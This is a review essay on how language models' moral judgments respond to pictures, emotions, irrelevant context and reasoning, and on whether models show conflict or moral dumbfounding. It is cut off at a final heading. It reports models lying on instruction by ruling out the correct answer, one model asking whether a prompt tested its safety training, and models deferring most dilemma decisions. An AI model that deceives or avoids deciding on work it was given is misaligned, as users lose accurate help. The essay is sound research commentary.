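In nine dilemmas, the ratio of lives saved to lives lost ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. Given the text, Llama 3.2 90B endorsed acting about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. With the picture, it endorsed acting 30% to 35% of the time at every ratio. LLaVA, a model with little safety training, went from endorsing about 10% of actions with the text to nearly all of them with the picture, regardless of how many people would die. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as sensitive to the numbers with the picture as with the text.

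Llama's result resembles an effect of load, but it doesn't show that any aversion to harm survived. In process dissociation, the 1:10 dilemmas can serve as the congruent cases and the 10:1 dilemmas as the incongruent ones. Llama's *U*, its sensitivity to outcomes, falls from 0.50 to about 0.05, while its *D*, its resistance to harm, falls only from 0.80 to about 0.68. Conway and Gawronski similarly found that load lowered people's *U* and left their *D* unchanged. But a model that ignored the dilemma and said no two thirds of the time would have a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 0.67, which are close to Llama's scores.

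Yang and colleagues tested for that aversion more directly by comparing harm used as a means with harm as a side effect. In text, the need to use someone as a means lowered Llama's log-odds of acting by 0.42, reducing the odds by about a third. With pictures, the reluctance disappeared (+0.06), and in GPT-4o-mini the effect became slightly positive (+0.15). LLaVA also became more willing to act when the decision-maker would benefit personally.

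Yang and colleagues conclude that pictures activate something like intuition, which overrides deliberation. That is hard to reconcile with Greene's theory, in which the aversion to using a person as a means is largely intuitive and so should have survived. Preferences for saving people over animals and children over adults also weakened sharply. The models seem to have used less of the information in the dilemma, regardless of which answer it supported. An inability to read the text in the pictures is not enough to explain this, since all six models could copy it out for these nine dilemmas with at least 95% accuracy, although copying text is easier than reading it and judging the case in a one-word answer.

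### Whose emotion, and about what

Saim and Jiang put the emotion into the description of the act. In one situation, the narrator buys a pedigree puppy from a breeder when a shelter dog is an option. One version of the sentence begins with "Feeling joy" and another with "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated the original and both emotional versions of 4,678 contested everyday situations, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

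Positive emotions raised Qwen 3 8B's ratings by an average of 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by only +0.12 and −0.24. Emotions also affected judgments with a more obvious answer. For example, a woman is more justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary than because she cheated on him. In up to 20% of the groups of such claims, adding an emotion made the model rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones.

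The emotion here belongs to the person acting, though, not to the judge. Some of the sentences began with phrases such as "Out of compassion", which state a motive, and many people think motives matter morally. Several models rated acts as more acceptable when the person felt remorse and less acceptable when the person felt relief. If the models had responded only to how pleasant the emotion words were, the effects would have been the opposite. The models apparently took remorse as a sign that the person recognised a wrong and relief as a sign that the person had got away with one.

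The rating prompt also encouraged an effect, because it presented all three versions together and included an instruction to consider how much the emotions changed the act's acceptability. Saim and Jiang report that people did not show the models' pattern, with average ratings of 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with positive emotions and 4.07 with negative ones. But only four people rated the situations, and one of them did show the models' pattern. All four rated acts as more acceptable with remorse, as the models tended to.

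In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested emotional detail in harder dilemmas. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The emotional versions added vivid descriptions, such as "terrified screams", of the suffering that breaking a moral rule would relieve. Across 22 models, these descriptions made rule-breaking more likely, by an average of 4.7 percentage points in dilemmas about killing. Stating the benefits of killing more explicitly had about twice the effect (10.1 points).

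The emotional descriptions therefore pushed the models towards the utilitarian verdict. This doesn't contradict Greene's theory, which concerns an aversion to harming the victim, because the descriptions arouse sympathy for the people who would be saved. A test of his theory would have to make the gang leader's death vivid instead.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Emotional detail shifted people's choices by 10.5 points and explicit consequences shifted them by 8.3, whereas most models responded more to consequences. The researchers suggest a dual-process explanation, since they had told people to follow their immediate intuitions. But the difference between the two effects in people is too uncertain to give a theory much support, because the 95% intervals run from 4 to 18 points for emotion and from 4 to 13 for consequences.

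### Does reasoning protect the verdict?

In the one comparison Shaw and colleagues made, unpleasant stories lowered Qwen3 4B's rule-following less when thinking was on. On 50 easy cases, rule-following fell by 7.4 percentage points with thinking off (from 95.5% to 88.0%) and by 1.2 with thinking on (from 99.4% to 98.2%). The researchers did not repeat the comparison on the hard cases or with another model.

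Reasoning did little to reduce the effect of the emotional details that Sauter and Schirmer added. The shift fell from 3.7 to 3.1 points in GPT-5.1 and from 6.8 to 6.3 in Qwen3 8B. One likely explanation is that the suffering in these dilemmas matters morally, so a model that thinks about it has no reason to ignore it. Reasoning reduced Qwen's response to explicit consequences more, from 17.5 to 11.6 points, although under Greene's theory reflection should give consequences more weight.

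Neither Saim and Jiang nor Yang and colleagues compared ratings with and without a chain of thought, but the captions in the picture experiment resemble one. Before judging, the models described the scene, the consequences and the moral conflict in words. Most models then responded to the number of lives much as they did with plain text. But they no longer had the picture when they answered, so the improvement may have come from removing it.

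Longer reasoning can also make distraction worse, at least on non-moral tasks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares shorter and longer answers to the same questions. When the prompt contained misleading material, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), DeepSeek R1's accuracy on easy maths questions with five distractors fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer. Accuracy fell only when the model set the length itself, so the model may write more because it has already gone wrong.

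### Treating the whole prompt as relevant

A simpler explanation for many of these effects is that models treat everything in a prompt as relevant. Writers seldom describe a smelly stranger and then ask about something unrelated, so it is reasonable for a model trained on their text to look for a connection. Shaw and colleagues published a reasoning trace in which Qwen suggested that the earlier experience might have put the user in a bad mood, and considered what someone in that mood would be likely to do. The question in their prompt, "Which of the following would you do?", invited this because "you" apparently referred to the same person who had met the drunk man.

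If Qwen was predicting how an irritated person would behave, its verdicts could change without any shortage of capacity. Telling it to ignore morally irrelevant context should then help, and it did. When Qwen answered without reasoning, the instruction cut the effect of unpleasant stories on the easy cases from 11.9 points to 1.8. The same instruction would help a person much less if they were trying to remember a string of digits.

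Llama doesn't fit this explanation as well. Its score fell by 20 points even after neutral stories, and unpleasant stories still lowered it by 31 when the model was told to ignore them. A model this small may lose track of the question after a long, unrelated paragraph. The effect of the pictures is also hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation, because they made most models less responsive to plainly relevant details, such as the number of people who would die.

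A string of digits would separate interference from interpretation better than a story or an emotion, because it implies nothing about anyone's mood or motives. But it might not change the verdicts at all, since three extra words had little effect on the maths scores of the models Gupta and colleagues tested.

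## Do models show signs of conflict in hard moral dilemmas?

Reasoning-trained models write longer chains of thought when two options are hard to choose between, and people take longer over the same choices. Models also rate some moral trade-offs as difficult. Neither result shows that following a rule competes with weighing outcomes inside the model, because close choices would also be difficult for a single process that weighs everything together.

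In people, the most reliable sign of conflict is lower confidence on a conflict dilemma than on its reversed version. A language model could show conflict by writing more before answering, or by splitting its probability between the answers, so that repeated samples disagree. It could also state less confidence in its verdict, or rate the choice as difficult when asked. These last two signs are weaker evidence because they are answers to further questions, and a model could have learned such answers from people's descriptions of hard choices.

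### Choosing between two offensive posts

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) compared 1,854 American adults with six reasoning-trained models on a content moderation task. Each person saw fifteen pairs of invented social media posts and from each pair chose the one more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts differed in the slur used (some had none), the topic, the author's apparent race and sex, and the replies and likes. The models judged the same pairs, about 27,000 in all. Davidson timed each person's first click and counted each model's reasoning tokens.

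When the two posts contain different slurs, one can pick the post with the worse slur and ignore everything else. This shortcut doesn't work when both posts contain the same slur or neither contains one. People took 31% longer on these matched pairs, and the models' reasoning was between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) longer.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a person's time includes reading the posts and clicking, while the token count covers only the reasoning. If reading and clicking took two thirds of a person's time, a 31% rise overall would mean thinking time nearly doubled.

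The design has two advantages for studying moral judgment. Davidson set the difficulty in advance by changing the posts, so there was no need to infer it from response times. The task also has no correct answer, unlike most problems that developers use to train models to reason.

The extra reasoning seems to have had some content. Three people read 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning and recorded which post features each mentioned. The topic came up in 95% of the summaries for matched pairs and 78% of the others, and replies and likes also came up more often for matched pairs. In one case Gemini chose the post with 26 likes over the one with 2, reasoning that more people were seeing it. The summaries may not reflect what produced the choices, but they are what one would expect if Gemini turned to secondary features once the main one no longer helped.

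### Why grouping raises the correlation

For single decisions, the correlation between the time a person took and the length of a model's reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged all the pairs with the same combination of slurs. The right-hand column gives the highest correlation that any predictor could reach, given the noise in the human averages.

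| Pairs grouped by | Groups | Correlation, six models | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs, topics and authors | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs only | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

One click is a very noisy measurement. The person may be a slow reader, or may have looked away. Suppose that the kind of pair accounts for a share *s* of the variation in people's times and that the rest is noise. Even a perfect measure of how hard each kind of pair is would then have a correlation of only √*s* with single times. With the average of *n* times, its correlation would be

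√( *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) ).

If *s* is 5%, the correlation is 0.22 for single decisions. With 28 groups of about 970 decisions each, it is 0.99.

Averaging alone doesn't create the match. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, because random grouping averages away the differences between kinds of pair along with the noise. The correlations were still 0.72 to 0.88 without the pairs in which both posts had the same slur.

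The high figure is therefore evidence that the kinds of case that slow people down also lengthen the models' reasoning, but it doesn't support the same claim about individual decisions. The correlation there is 0.19, so the length of a model's reasoning about one pair accounts for less than 4% of the variation in how long a person takes over it.

### Problems with correct answers

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues had already found a similar match on seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic and logic. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the models wrote more tokens on the problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the correlations for DeepSeek-R1 as 0.57 on average within a kind of problem and 0.97 across kinds. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven points, ranging from simple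 sums to puzzles about coloured grids.

Human and model effort also match when the form of a question doesn't indicate its difficulty. Arthur (2026, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*) asked 120 people which of two explanations best fitted the beginning and end of a short story. After Arthur controlled for question length, the correlations between human and model effort ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning-trained models. DeepSeek V3, a model without reasoning training that was told to think step by step, reached 0.20, so some of the match may not depend on reasoning training.

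Critics doubt that the length of a model's reasoning measures effort. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned and found that its accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They suggest that models have learned to write more about harder problems because such problems had longer solutions in the training data.

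Hu and Wang defend the match between reasoning length and human response times, but end up fairly close to this view. They ran the same model and a smaller version of it at low, medium and high effort. The setting hardly changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic, and the correlation with human times stayed the same on all six tasks. They also compared easier and harder arithmetic, such as sums of two numbers and sums of three, and the models used more tokens on the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons. A simple habit of writing at length would not track difficulty this closely. But Hu and Wang also conclude that the models learned in training how much to write for different kinds of problems.

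A long reasoning chain about a moral dilemma may therefore reflect a learned habit of discussing dilemmas at length. Davidson's posts were new and similar in format, so the models can't have memorised how much to write about each pair. But Davidson allows that they may have learned to reason longer about ambiguous comparisons in general.

A long reasoning chain can also be a sign that the model has made a mistake. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), models wrote more tokens when they got a problem wrong than when they got the same problem right, whereas people spent less time on the trials they got wrong. A moral dilemma has no correct answer, so accuracy can't be used to tell whether a long chain reflects careful weighing or confusion.

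### Longer reasoning before an untruthful answer

A model's reasoning might get longer when it has to override the answer it would otherwise give. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 210 multiple-choice questions, some of them moral. The researchers told three models to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who answers without caring what is true.

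The models used fewer reasoning tokens when telling the truth than when lying: 10% fewer in Gemma 4, 51% fewer in gpt-oss-120b and 68% fewer in Qwen 3.5. Gemma also skipped reasoning in 28% of its truthful replies but only 6% of its lying ones. In some of the reasoning that led to lies, the model seemed to override the truthful answer by identifying the correct option, ruling it out and then choosing among the others.

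The third role, someone who doesn't care about the truth, is a problem for this interpretation. Such a person has nothing to suppress, so Morales and colleagues expected this role to need the least reasoning. But all three models wrote more in this role than as truth-tellers, and Qwen wrote more than it did as a liar. In parts of its reasoning, Qwen discusses what the role requires and whether the instruction is a test of its safety training. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that working out the role could explain the longer chains.

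When told to lie, gpt-oss-120b produced roughly twice as much reasoning on moral topics and 2.3 times as much on non-moral ones, so the effect was no stronger for moral questions. Longer reasoning can therefore come from an odd instruction as easily as from a moral conflict, and experimenters who compare lengths need to keep the instructions the same.

### Difficult choices with the same answer

In *Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025), the difficulty that models report does not seem to match the choices they make. The study gave three kinds of trade-off to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 15 runs for each model. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value, one that people think should not be for sale, against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when the head of a company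 can afford to improve either a factory's safety or its environmental protection. A routine trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as the choice between a better-paid job and a shorter commute.

The models chose by setting a slider between the two options, then answered five questions about how difficult the decision was.

| | Average difficulty | Option 1 | Undecided | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
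| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |

In the tragic cases, the models chose the option that protected people from immediate danger, which was always the first option, in 52 of 60 trials (nearly 87%). In earlier research with the same method, people split about evenly. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models express concern for both values while following a fixed and hidden ranking, hence the phrase "crocodile tears". The Ash Center's press release, *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, contrasts this ranking with genuine ethical deliberation.

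The inference is weak because a hard choice can have a consistent answer. A nurse with one free bed may find it terrible to turn away the patient with the worse chances and still do so every time.

The comparison with people also confuses disagreement between people with inconsistency in one person's answers. A group can split evenly even if each member has a firm view and would give the same answer in all fifteen tests. Running one model fifteen times is more like questioning one person repeatedly, so the experiment had closer to four participants than sixty. All four models favoured safety, which does suggest a shared leaning, though developers train their models on much the same text.

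The order of the options is another possible cause. The safety option came first in both tragic scenarios, and Hubbard and colleagues report no version with the order reversed. In the routine cases, where no sacred value was at stake, the models chose the first option in 26 of the 29 trials in which they took a side (90%), compared with 96% in the tragic cases. The first option may have been more attractive in the routine cases too, but a preference for the option listed first would produce the same figures.

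Models can give uniform answers even when they have no reason to prefer one. In *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), DeepSeek and GPT-4 put more than 99% of their probability on a single outcome when asked to flip a coin, which is not evidence that they value that outcome more.

The slider settings also fit the difficulty ratings better than the count of choices does. Lower settings meant a stronger preference for the first option, and the average was 1.48 in the taboo cases and 2.65 in the tragic ones. The models leaned the same way in both, but less strongly in the tragic cases, where two sacred values were at stake. The count of choices misses this difference because it treats every setting on one side of the midpoint as the same choice.

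People find tragic trade-offs harder than routine ones, but the models on average rated the two about equally hard. GPT-4o followed the human order in 13 of its 15 runs, and Claude in only one. Most of these models seem to rate a choice as difficult when neither option is clearly better, whether or not anything sacred is lost. Davidson's matched pairs were difficult in the same sense.

Hubbard and colleagues could still be right that models follow a fixed ranking. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that, in decisions about which patient should get a transplant, models agree with people where people are nearly unanimous, but in several contested cases most models consistently favour the option that most people reject. Varying the stakes would test for a ranking. A model that kept choosing safety even when the gain in safety was trivial and the pollution catastrophic would be following a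 ranking, whereas a model that switched at some point would be weighing safety against pollution.

Models may also commit to an answer less often when they can easily avoid giving one. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let six models hand over a decision instead of making it, and they did so in 68% to 100% of self-driving-car dilemmas. The paper interprets this as recognition that such decisions are uncertain, but it could equally be a learned habit of deferring on moral subjects.

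### Why a close choice is not a conflict

A small calculation makes clear why effort that grows with difficulty doesn't show two competing processes. Let *n* be the weight a model gives to the lives saved and *h* the weight it gives to the harm, and suppose that it endorses the sacrifice with probability

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*n* − *h*)).

Only the difference between the two weights matters here, so very different cases can look the same from outside:

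| | *n* | *h* | P(yes) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reasons on both sides, balanced | 3 | 3 | 50% | 1 bit |
| No reason on either side | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| Strong reasons on both sides, unbalanced | 6 | 3 | 95% | about 0.3 bits |
| A reason on one side only | 3 | 0 | 95% | about 0.3 bits |

Divided probabilities therefore measure how close a choice is. They miss a real conflict when one side wins easily, as the third row shows. The footbridge case, for example, sets a rule against an outcome, but most models answer it quite consistently. Probabilities can also be divided when there is no conflict, as when a model compares two posts with the same slur and has no reason to prefer either. If models also reason longer when a choice is closer, the length of their reasoning has the same defect as a measure of conflict.

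Davidson found that people's response times formed a single peak, but the distribution of reasoning lengths departed from a single peak in five of the six models. Reasoning chains were short when the two slurs were far apart in offensiveness and long when they were close. This pattern resembles a fast mode and a slow mode, but Davidson points out that a single process given a mix of easy and hard pairs could also produce it.

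A model's answers can also be split because the question is unclear. GPT-4o gave split verdicts on the switch case until Himmelreich's prompt described the case, even though the moral conflict was the same.

### Probabilities and activations in moral cases

A better test would compare a conflict dilemma with its reversed version, as psychologists do with people. Parts of this test exist for models.

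In Yang and colleagues' plain-text dilemmas, Llama 3.2 90B's rates of endorsing action correspond to an entropy of 0.47 bits at the worst ratio of lives, where there is no conflict, and 0.97 bits at the best, where there is. Dual-process theory would predict this increase, but the rates pool nine dilemmas, so the model could have been certain about each one, answering yes to some and no to others.

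The same problem affects Shaw and colleagues' average probabilities for easy and hard cases. The easy and hard cases were also different stories, so they may differ in more than how much conflict they involve. To show that a model is divided, researchers would have to report its probabilities for each dilemma.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) uses a method that could test for conflict. It gives a model an honest and a deceptive option, such as correcting a manager who has praised the user for a colleague's work or accepting the praise. It measures the probability of each option right after the question and again after the model has reasoned, in some runs for a set length of 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Applied to the footbridge case and a reversed version of it, the method would show whether a model is initially divided between the options and whether reasoning resolves that division.

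Stated confidence looks less promising as a sign of conflict. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) lists the small Llama model's replies to trolley problems along with the confidence it stated. In one reply, the model endorsed diverting the trolley and gave its confidence as 8. It also gave 8 in several replies where it wrote that there was no one right answer and never chose, so the number can't measure confidence in a verdict.

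Some researchers have looked for conflict in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses probes, simple classifiers that find the direction in which activations shift when a text has a certain feature. It compares the direction for dilemmas in which two moral values clash with the directions for the two values separately. About 12% of the dilemma direction lay in the plane defined by the two value directions, compared with about 4% for unrelated pairs of values. The two values contributed roughly equally, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the model represents both before it settles on either.

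The other 88% of the direction lay outside that plane. The paper suggests that the model encodes the conflict itself. This is possible, but a probe can pick up anything that dilemmas have in common, including their typical wording. Even if the model does represent the conflict, the representation needn't affect the verdict, because a model has to represent both sides of a dilemma just to summarise it.

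Closely matched texts would reduce the problem with wording. *U-Space* (2026) uses such texts to study uncertainty in non-moral questions. In one pair, two delivery vans hold different numbers of crates, and the question is how many crates someone loaded. One version says "it" was three-quarters full, which leaves the van unclear, and the other names the van. Averaging the differences between Qwen3.5's activations for such pairs and translating the result into words gave terms such as "uncertain" and "ambiguous".

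Neither activation study compares conflict and reversed versions of the same sacrificial dilemma. The two versions could differ only in their numbers. Making the same change to the numbers in a story where nobody has to be harmed would then show how much of any difference comes from the arithmetic.

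## Can language models be morally dumbfounded?

Nobody has shown that a language model will keep condemning an act while admitting that it has no reason to, as dumbfounded people do. Models condemn many of the same harmless taboos as people, but researchers have hardly begun to test whether models still condemn them once their reasons have been ruled out. Dumbfounding in people is also less well established than its fame suggests, and the main objections to the human experiments apply to any similar experiment on models.

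### Julie and Mark

Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy devised the best-known test in 2000. In their story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to make love once. They use two kinds of contraception, both enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked students whether this was OK and then played devil's advocate, pointing to the contraception if a student mentioned inbreeding and replying that no harm was done if a student expected emotional damage.

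At the start, 20% of the students said it was OK, and by the end 32% did. According to Haidt, many of the rest eventually said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was. He took this as support for his social intuitionist model. The study had only about 30 participants, all from one university, and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Going by the figures, 68% of the students were dumbfounded, but that includes everyone the interviewer failed to persuade, even anyone who still had a good reason. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that most people do have one, because they don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable) to 100. The students mostly accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would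 be no bad consequences (20).

In a second study, Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. All 21 said that they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. They still seemed dumbfounded, because none of the 19 who heard the counter-argument changed their verdict, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most explained that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm. Ten students had objected that incest breaks a moral rule, an objection that the absence of harm doesn't refute, but seven of them still ended up saying they had no reason.

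A third study was designed to count genuine cases of dumbfounding. Only 14 of 53 students believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for enjoyment is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had condemned the siblings. In interviews, one changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one dumbfounded student, about 2% of the 53.

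This low figure depends partly on the denominator, which includes 39 students who could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they answered. Among the other 14, four (29%) appeared dumbfounded before the interviews and one (7%) afterwards. Because the group is so small, the 95% interval around that 7% runs from almost zero to about 34%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Haidt's procedure overcounts dumbfounding than that dumbfounding doesn't exist.

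### Later measurements

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that ticking a reason on a list doesn't show that a verdict rests on it. They also point out that Royzman's final interviews pressured people to be consistent. In their own studies, they excluded only participants who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it unprompted. A second study also checked whether people applied their reasons about harm consistently to other situations. Few people met all three conditions, and by this standard some of the remaining participants were dumbfounded.

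To measure this in larger groups, McHugh and his collaborators replaced the interviewer with a questionnaire. After several counter-arguments, participants read a defence of the act and choose one of three answers: there is nothing wrong with it, it is wrong but they can't think of a reason, or it is wrong and they can give a valid reason. Participants who choose the second answer are counted as dumbfounded. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), 20% of a student sample and 16% of an online sample chose it. In an interview version in the same paper, participants admitted having no reason 17% of the time.

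In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the questionnaire to people outside the West: 42 in China, 181 from India and 253 mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. The table gives the share who called the act wrong but could not think of a reason.

| Act | China | India | Mostly Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing someone off a bridge to save five | 21% | 26% | 19% |
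| Stealing a drug to save one's wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Sex between siblings | 17% | 18% | not asked |
| Eating flesh from a corpse due to be discarded | 31% | 24% | not asked |
| Eating the family dog after a car has killed it | not asked | not asked | 16% |
| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | not asked | not asked | 9% |

The first row should make us cautious about the measure. Everyone who reads the story knows that pushing someone off a bridge kills them, so the 26% of the Indian sample who said they couldn't think of a reason can't have lacked one in any ordinary sense. They may have meant that they had no answer to the argument on the screen, which is close to what Royzman's students said about their interviews.

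In *Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues tested how cognitive load affects people's ability to justify their moral judgments. They reasoned that finding a reason takes more deliberation than repeating a habitual verdict or giving in to the counter-argument. In the first of four experiments, a memory task cut the share of people who said they had a reason from 64% to 36%, and most of the difference was a rise in people answering "nothing wrong". In the third, the share fell from 67% to 53%, and dumbfounded answers rose from 8% to 25%. The other two experiments found no significant effect.

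A later preregistered experiment with 1,686 people, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), found that cognitive load reduced reason-giving and increased dumbfounding without changing people's judgments. This is probably the best evidence that people can keep a moral judgment when they can't give reasons for it. The result fits Haidt's account, but it doesn't show that the reasons never mattered, since a distracted person may be unable to recall an argument that convinced them years ago.

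### Models and harmless taboos

The 2025 preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* gave stories of this kind to GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models' judgments resembled people's, but the models condemned the acts somewhat less and were less inclined to want anyone to prevent them. Their ratings of how wrong an act was depended on how bothersome they rated it, not on how harmful. The researchers conclude that the models reproduce the key structure of human moral intuition, even though they have learned only from text.

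Researchers disagree about how to explain moral dumbfounding even in humans. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, argue that people condemn harmless taboo acts because the acts were risky, much as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. In one experiment, 205 people judged a version of the Julie and Mark story about first cousins and a separate story about a woman who eats human flesh. People who thought harm had been more likely tended to rate the acts as more wrong, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.57. In a later experiment, drawing people's attention to possible harms made their verdicts harsher.

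Disgust correlated even more strongly with wrongness, though, at 0.80 for the cousins and 0.71 for the cannibalism. Disgust and perceived risk are also correlated with each other. The published correlations imply that, with disgust held constant, perceived risk correlates with wrongness at only about 0.18 for the cousins and 0.31 for the cannibalism. With risk held constant, disgust still correlates with wrongness at about 0.67 and 0.58. Royzman and colleagues found the opposite in their third study, where doubts about the siblings' future relationship predicted disapproval better than disgust did.

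The difference may come from the questions. Royzman measured physical disgust, whereas Stanley and colleagues asked people how disgusted they felt, and people also use "disgusted" to express moral disapproval. "Bothersome" is even vaguer, so a model that rates an act as both bothersome and wrong may be giving nearly the same answer twice. The link between the two ratings is therefore weak evidence that anything like a feeling is behind the verdict.

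Harm is also at a disadvantage as a predictor if the models simply accept that nobody was hurt. Their harm ratings would then all be low, and a rating that hardly varies can't predict much. If two ratings normally have a correlation of *r*, and the spread of one shrinks to a fraction *k* of its usual size, the correlation becomes

*rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²),

assuming that the underlying relationship is linear and stays the same. With *r* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.3, it falls to about 0.22. The stories are harmless by design, so a model that takes them at their word could care about harm a great deal in other cases and show little sign of it here.

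The second study in the preprint tested whether GPT-5 would help with the questionable acts. It consistently condemned them, yet often complied when asked directly for help. It always refused in a control scenario where the user stated a malicious purpose. The researchers treat this gap between judgment and action as a serious problem for alignment. That seems too strong for harmless acts, since a person can think it wrong to eat a dead pet and still regard it as the owner's business. The contrast does suggest that GPT-5's refusals depend on malice or harm in a way that its condemnations do not.

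### One objection to GPT-4

In *The moral reasoning of LLMs* (2024), Denis Bonnay and Joseph Enguehard came closer to Haidt's interview by arguing with the model. They told GPT-4 to play a graduate student taking part in a study and to rate how wrong seven acts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The acts included cutting up a national flag for cleaning rags, eating the family dog, and having sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

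GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with human disapproval but looked more severe. The comparison of severity is unreliable because the human figures were the percentage of people who thought someone should stop the act. It therefore doesn't conflict with the leniency found in the later models.

GPT-4 gave the chicken story 95 out of 100. It called the behaviour unsanitary, disrespectful and contrary to social norms, and mentioned food poisoning. Bonnay and Enguehard replied that the act was gross but harmed nobody. GPT-4 agreed that there was no direct victim and lowered its rating to 89, but still condemned the act. It now relied more on what most people would think, and repeated its points about disrespect and food poisoning.

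Across the stories, the model's ratings always moved in the direction of the argument, whether towards or away from condemnation. Bonnay and Enguehard see this as evidence that the model responds to moral reasons. But a six-point fall after the model lost the most obvious reason for condemning an act could equally illustrate Haidt's point that reasons matter little. The experiment can't distinguish between these readings, because it didn't test how far the rating would fall after an objection with no content.

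A model would have to do four things to count as dumbfounded in the sense that Haidt had in mind:

| What the model must do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Accept that no harm occurred | GPT-4 accepted that the act had no direct victim, but still cited a health risk |
| Give up each of its reasons | GPT-4 faced a single counter-argument and went on giving reasons |
| Keep its verdict | GPT-4 did so after that one counter-argument |
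| Admit that it has no reason left | Apparently no published test |

McHugh's questionnaire would be easy to adapt. A model can choose among the three answers with a single token, and the experimenter can read the probability of each. Comparing direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought would also connect the results to the load experiments. If writing out reasoning affects models the way undisturbed thinking affects people, "wrong, but I can't think of a reason" should be more common among the direct answers, while the share of condemnations should be about the same in both conditions.

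### Models don't run out of reasons

A person who says "I don't know, it's just wrong" has usually searched for a reason and failed to find one. A language model asked to justify a verdict writes a likely continuation, and people in its training text normally give reasons when asked. It can produce a fifth post-hoc explanation as fluently as the first. In an open conversation, a model may therefore never look dumbfounded, even if none of the reasons it gives influenced its verdict.

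The three-answer question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a model can claim to have a valid reason without giving one. The experimenter should ask for the reason and then check whether the model applies it elsewhere, as McHugh and colleagues did with people. If the risk of food poisoning justifies rating the chicken story 89 out of 100, a man who knowingly eats undercooked chicken should get a similar rating. If he gets 10, the health risk explains very little of the verdict. This check can expose a reason that doesn't support the verdict, but finding out what produced the verdict takes other methods.

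It is also unclear what should count as a reason. Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2023) argue in *Dumbfounded by the Facts?* that Haidt's story creates the dumbfounding it is supposed to reveal. For many people, it is wrong for Julie and Mark to sleep together precisely because they are brother and sister. Haidt treats this as incidental and asks about two consenting adults who "happen to be siblings", so the most natural objection no longer counts. On this view, participants still have their reasons, but a clash between two ways of describing the case confuses them.

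Researchers would therefore disagree about whether a model that replies "because it's incest" is dumbfounded. In the 2017 questionnaires, counting such bare declarations as dumbfounding raised the rate from 20% to 32% among students and from 16% to 24% among online participants. The later cross-cultural studies counted only people who explicitly said they had no reason, which would be the safer rule for models too.

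### Models may give in without a reason

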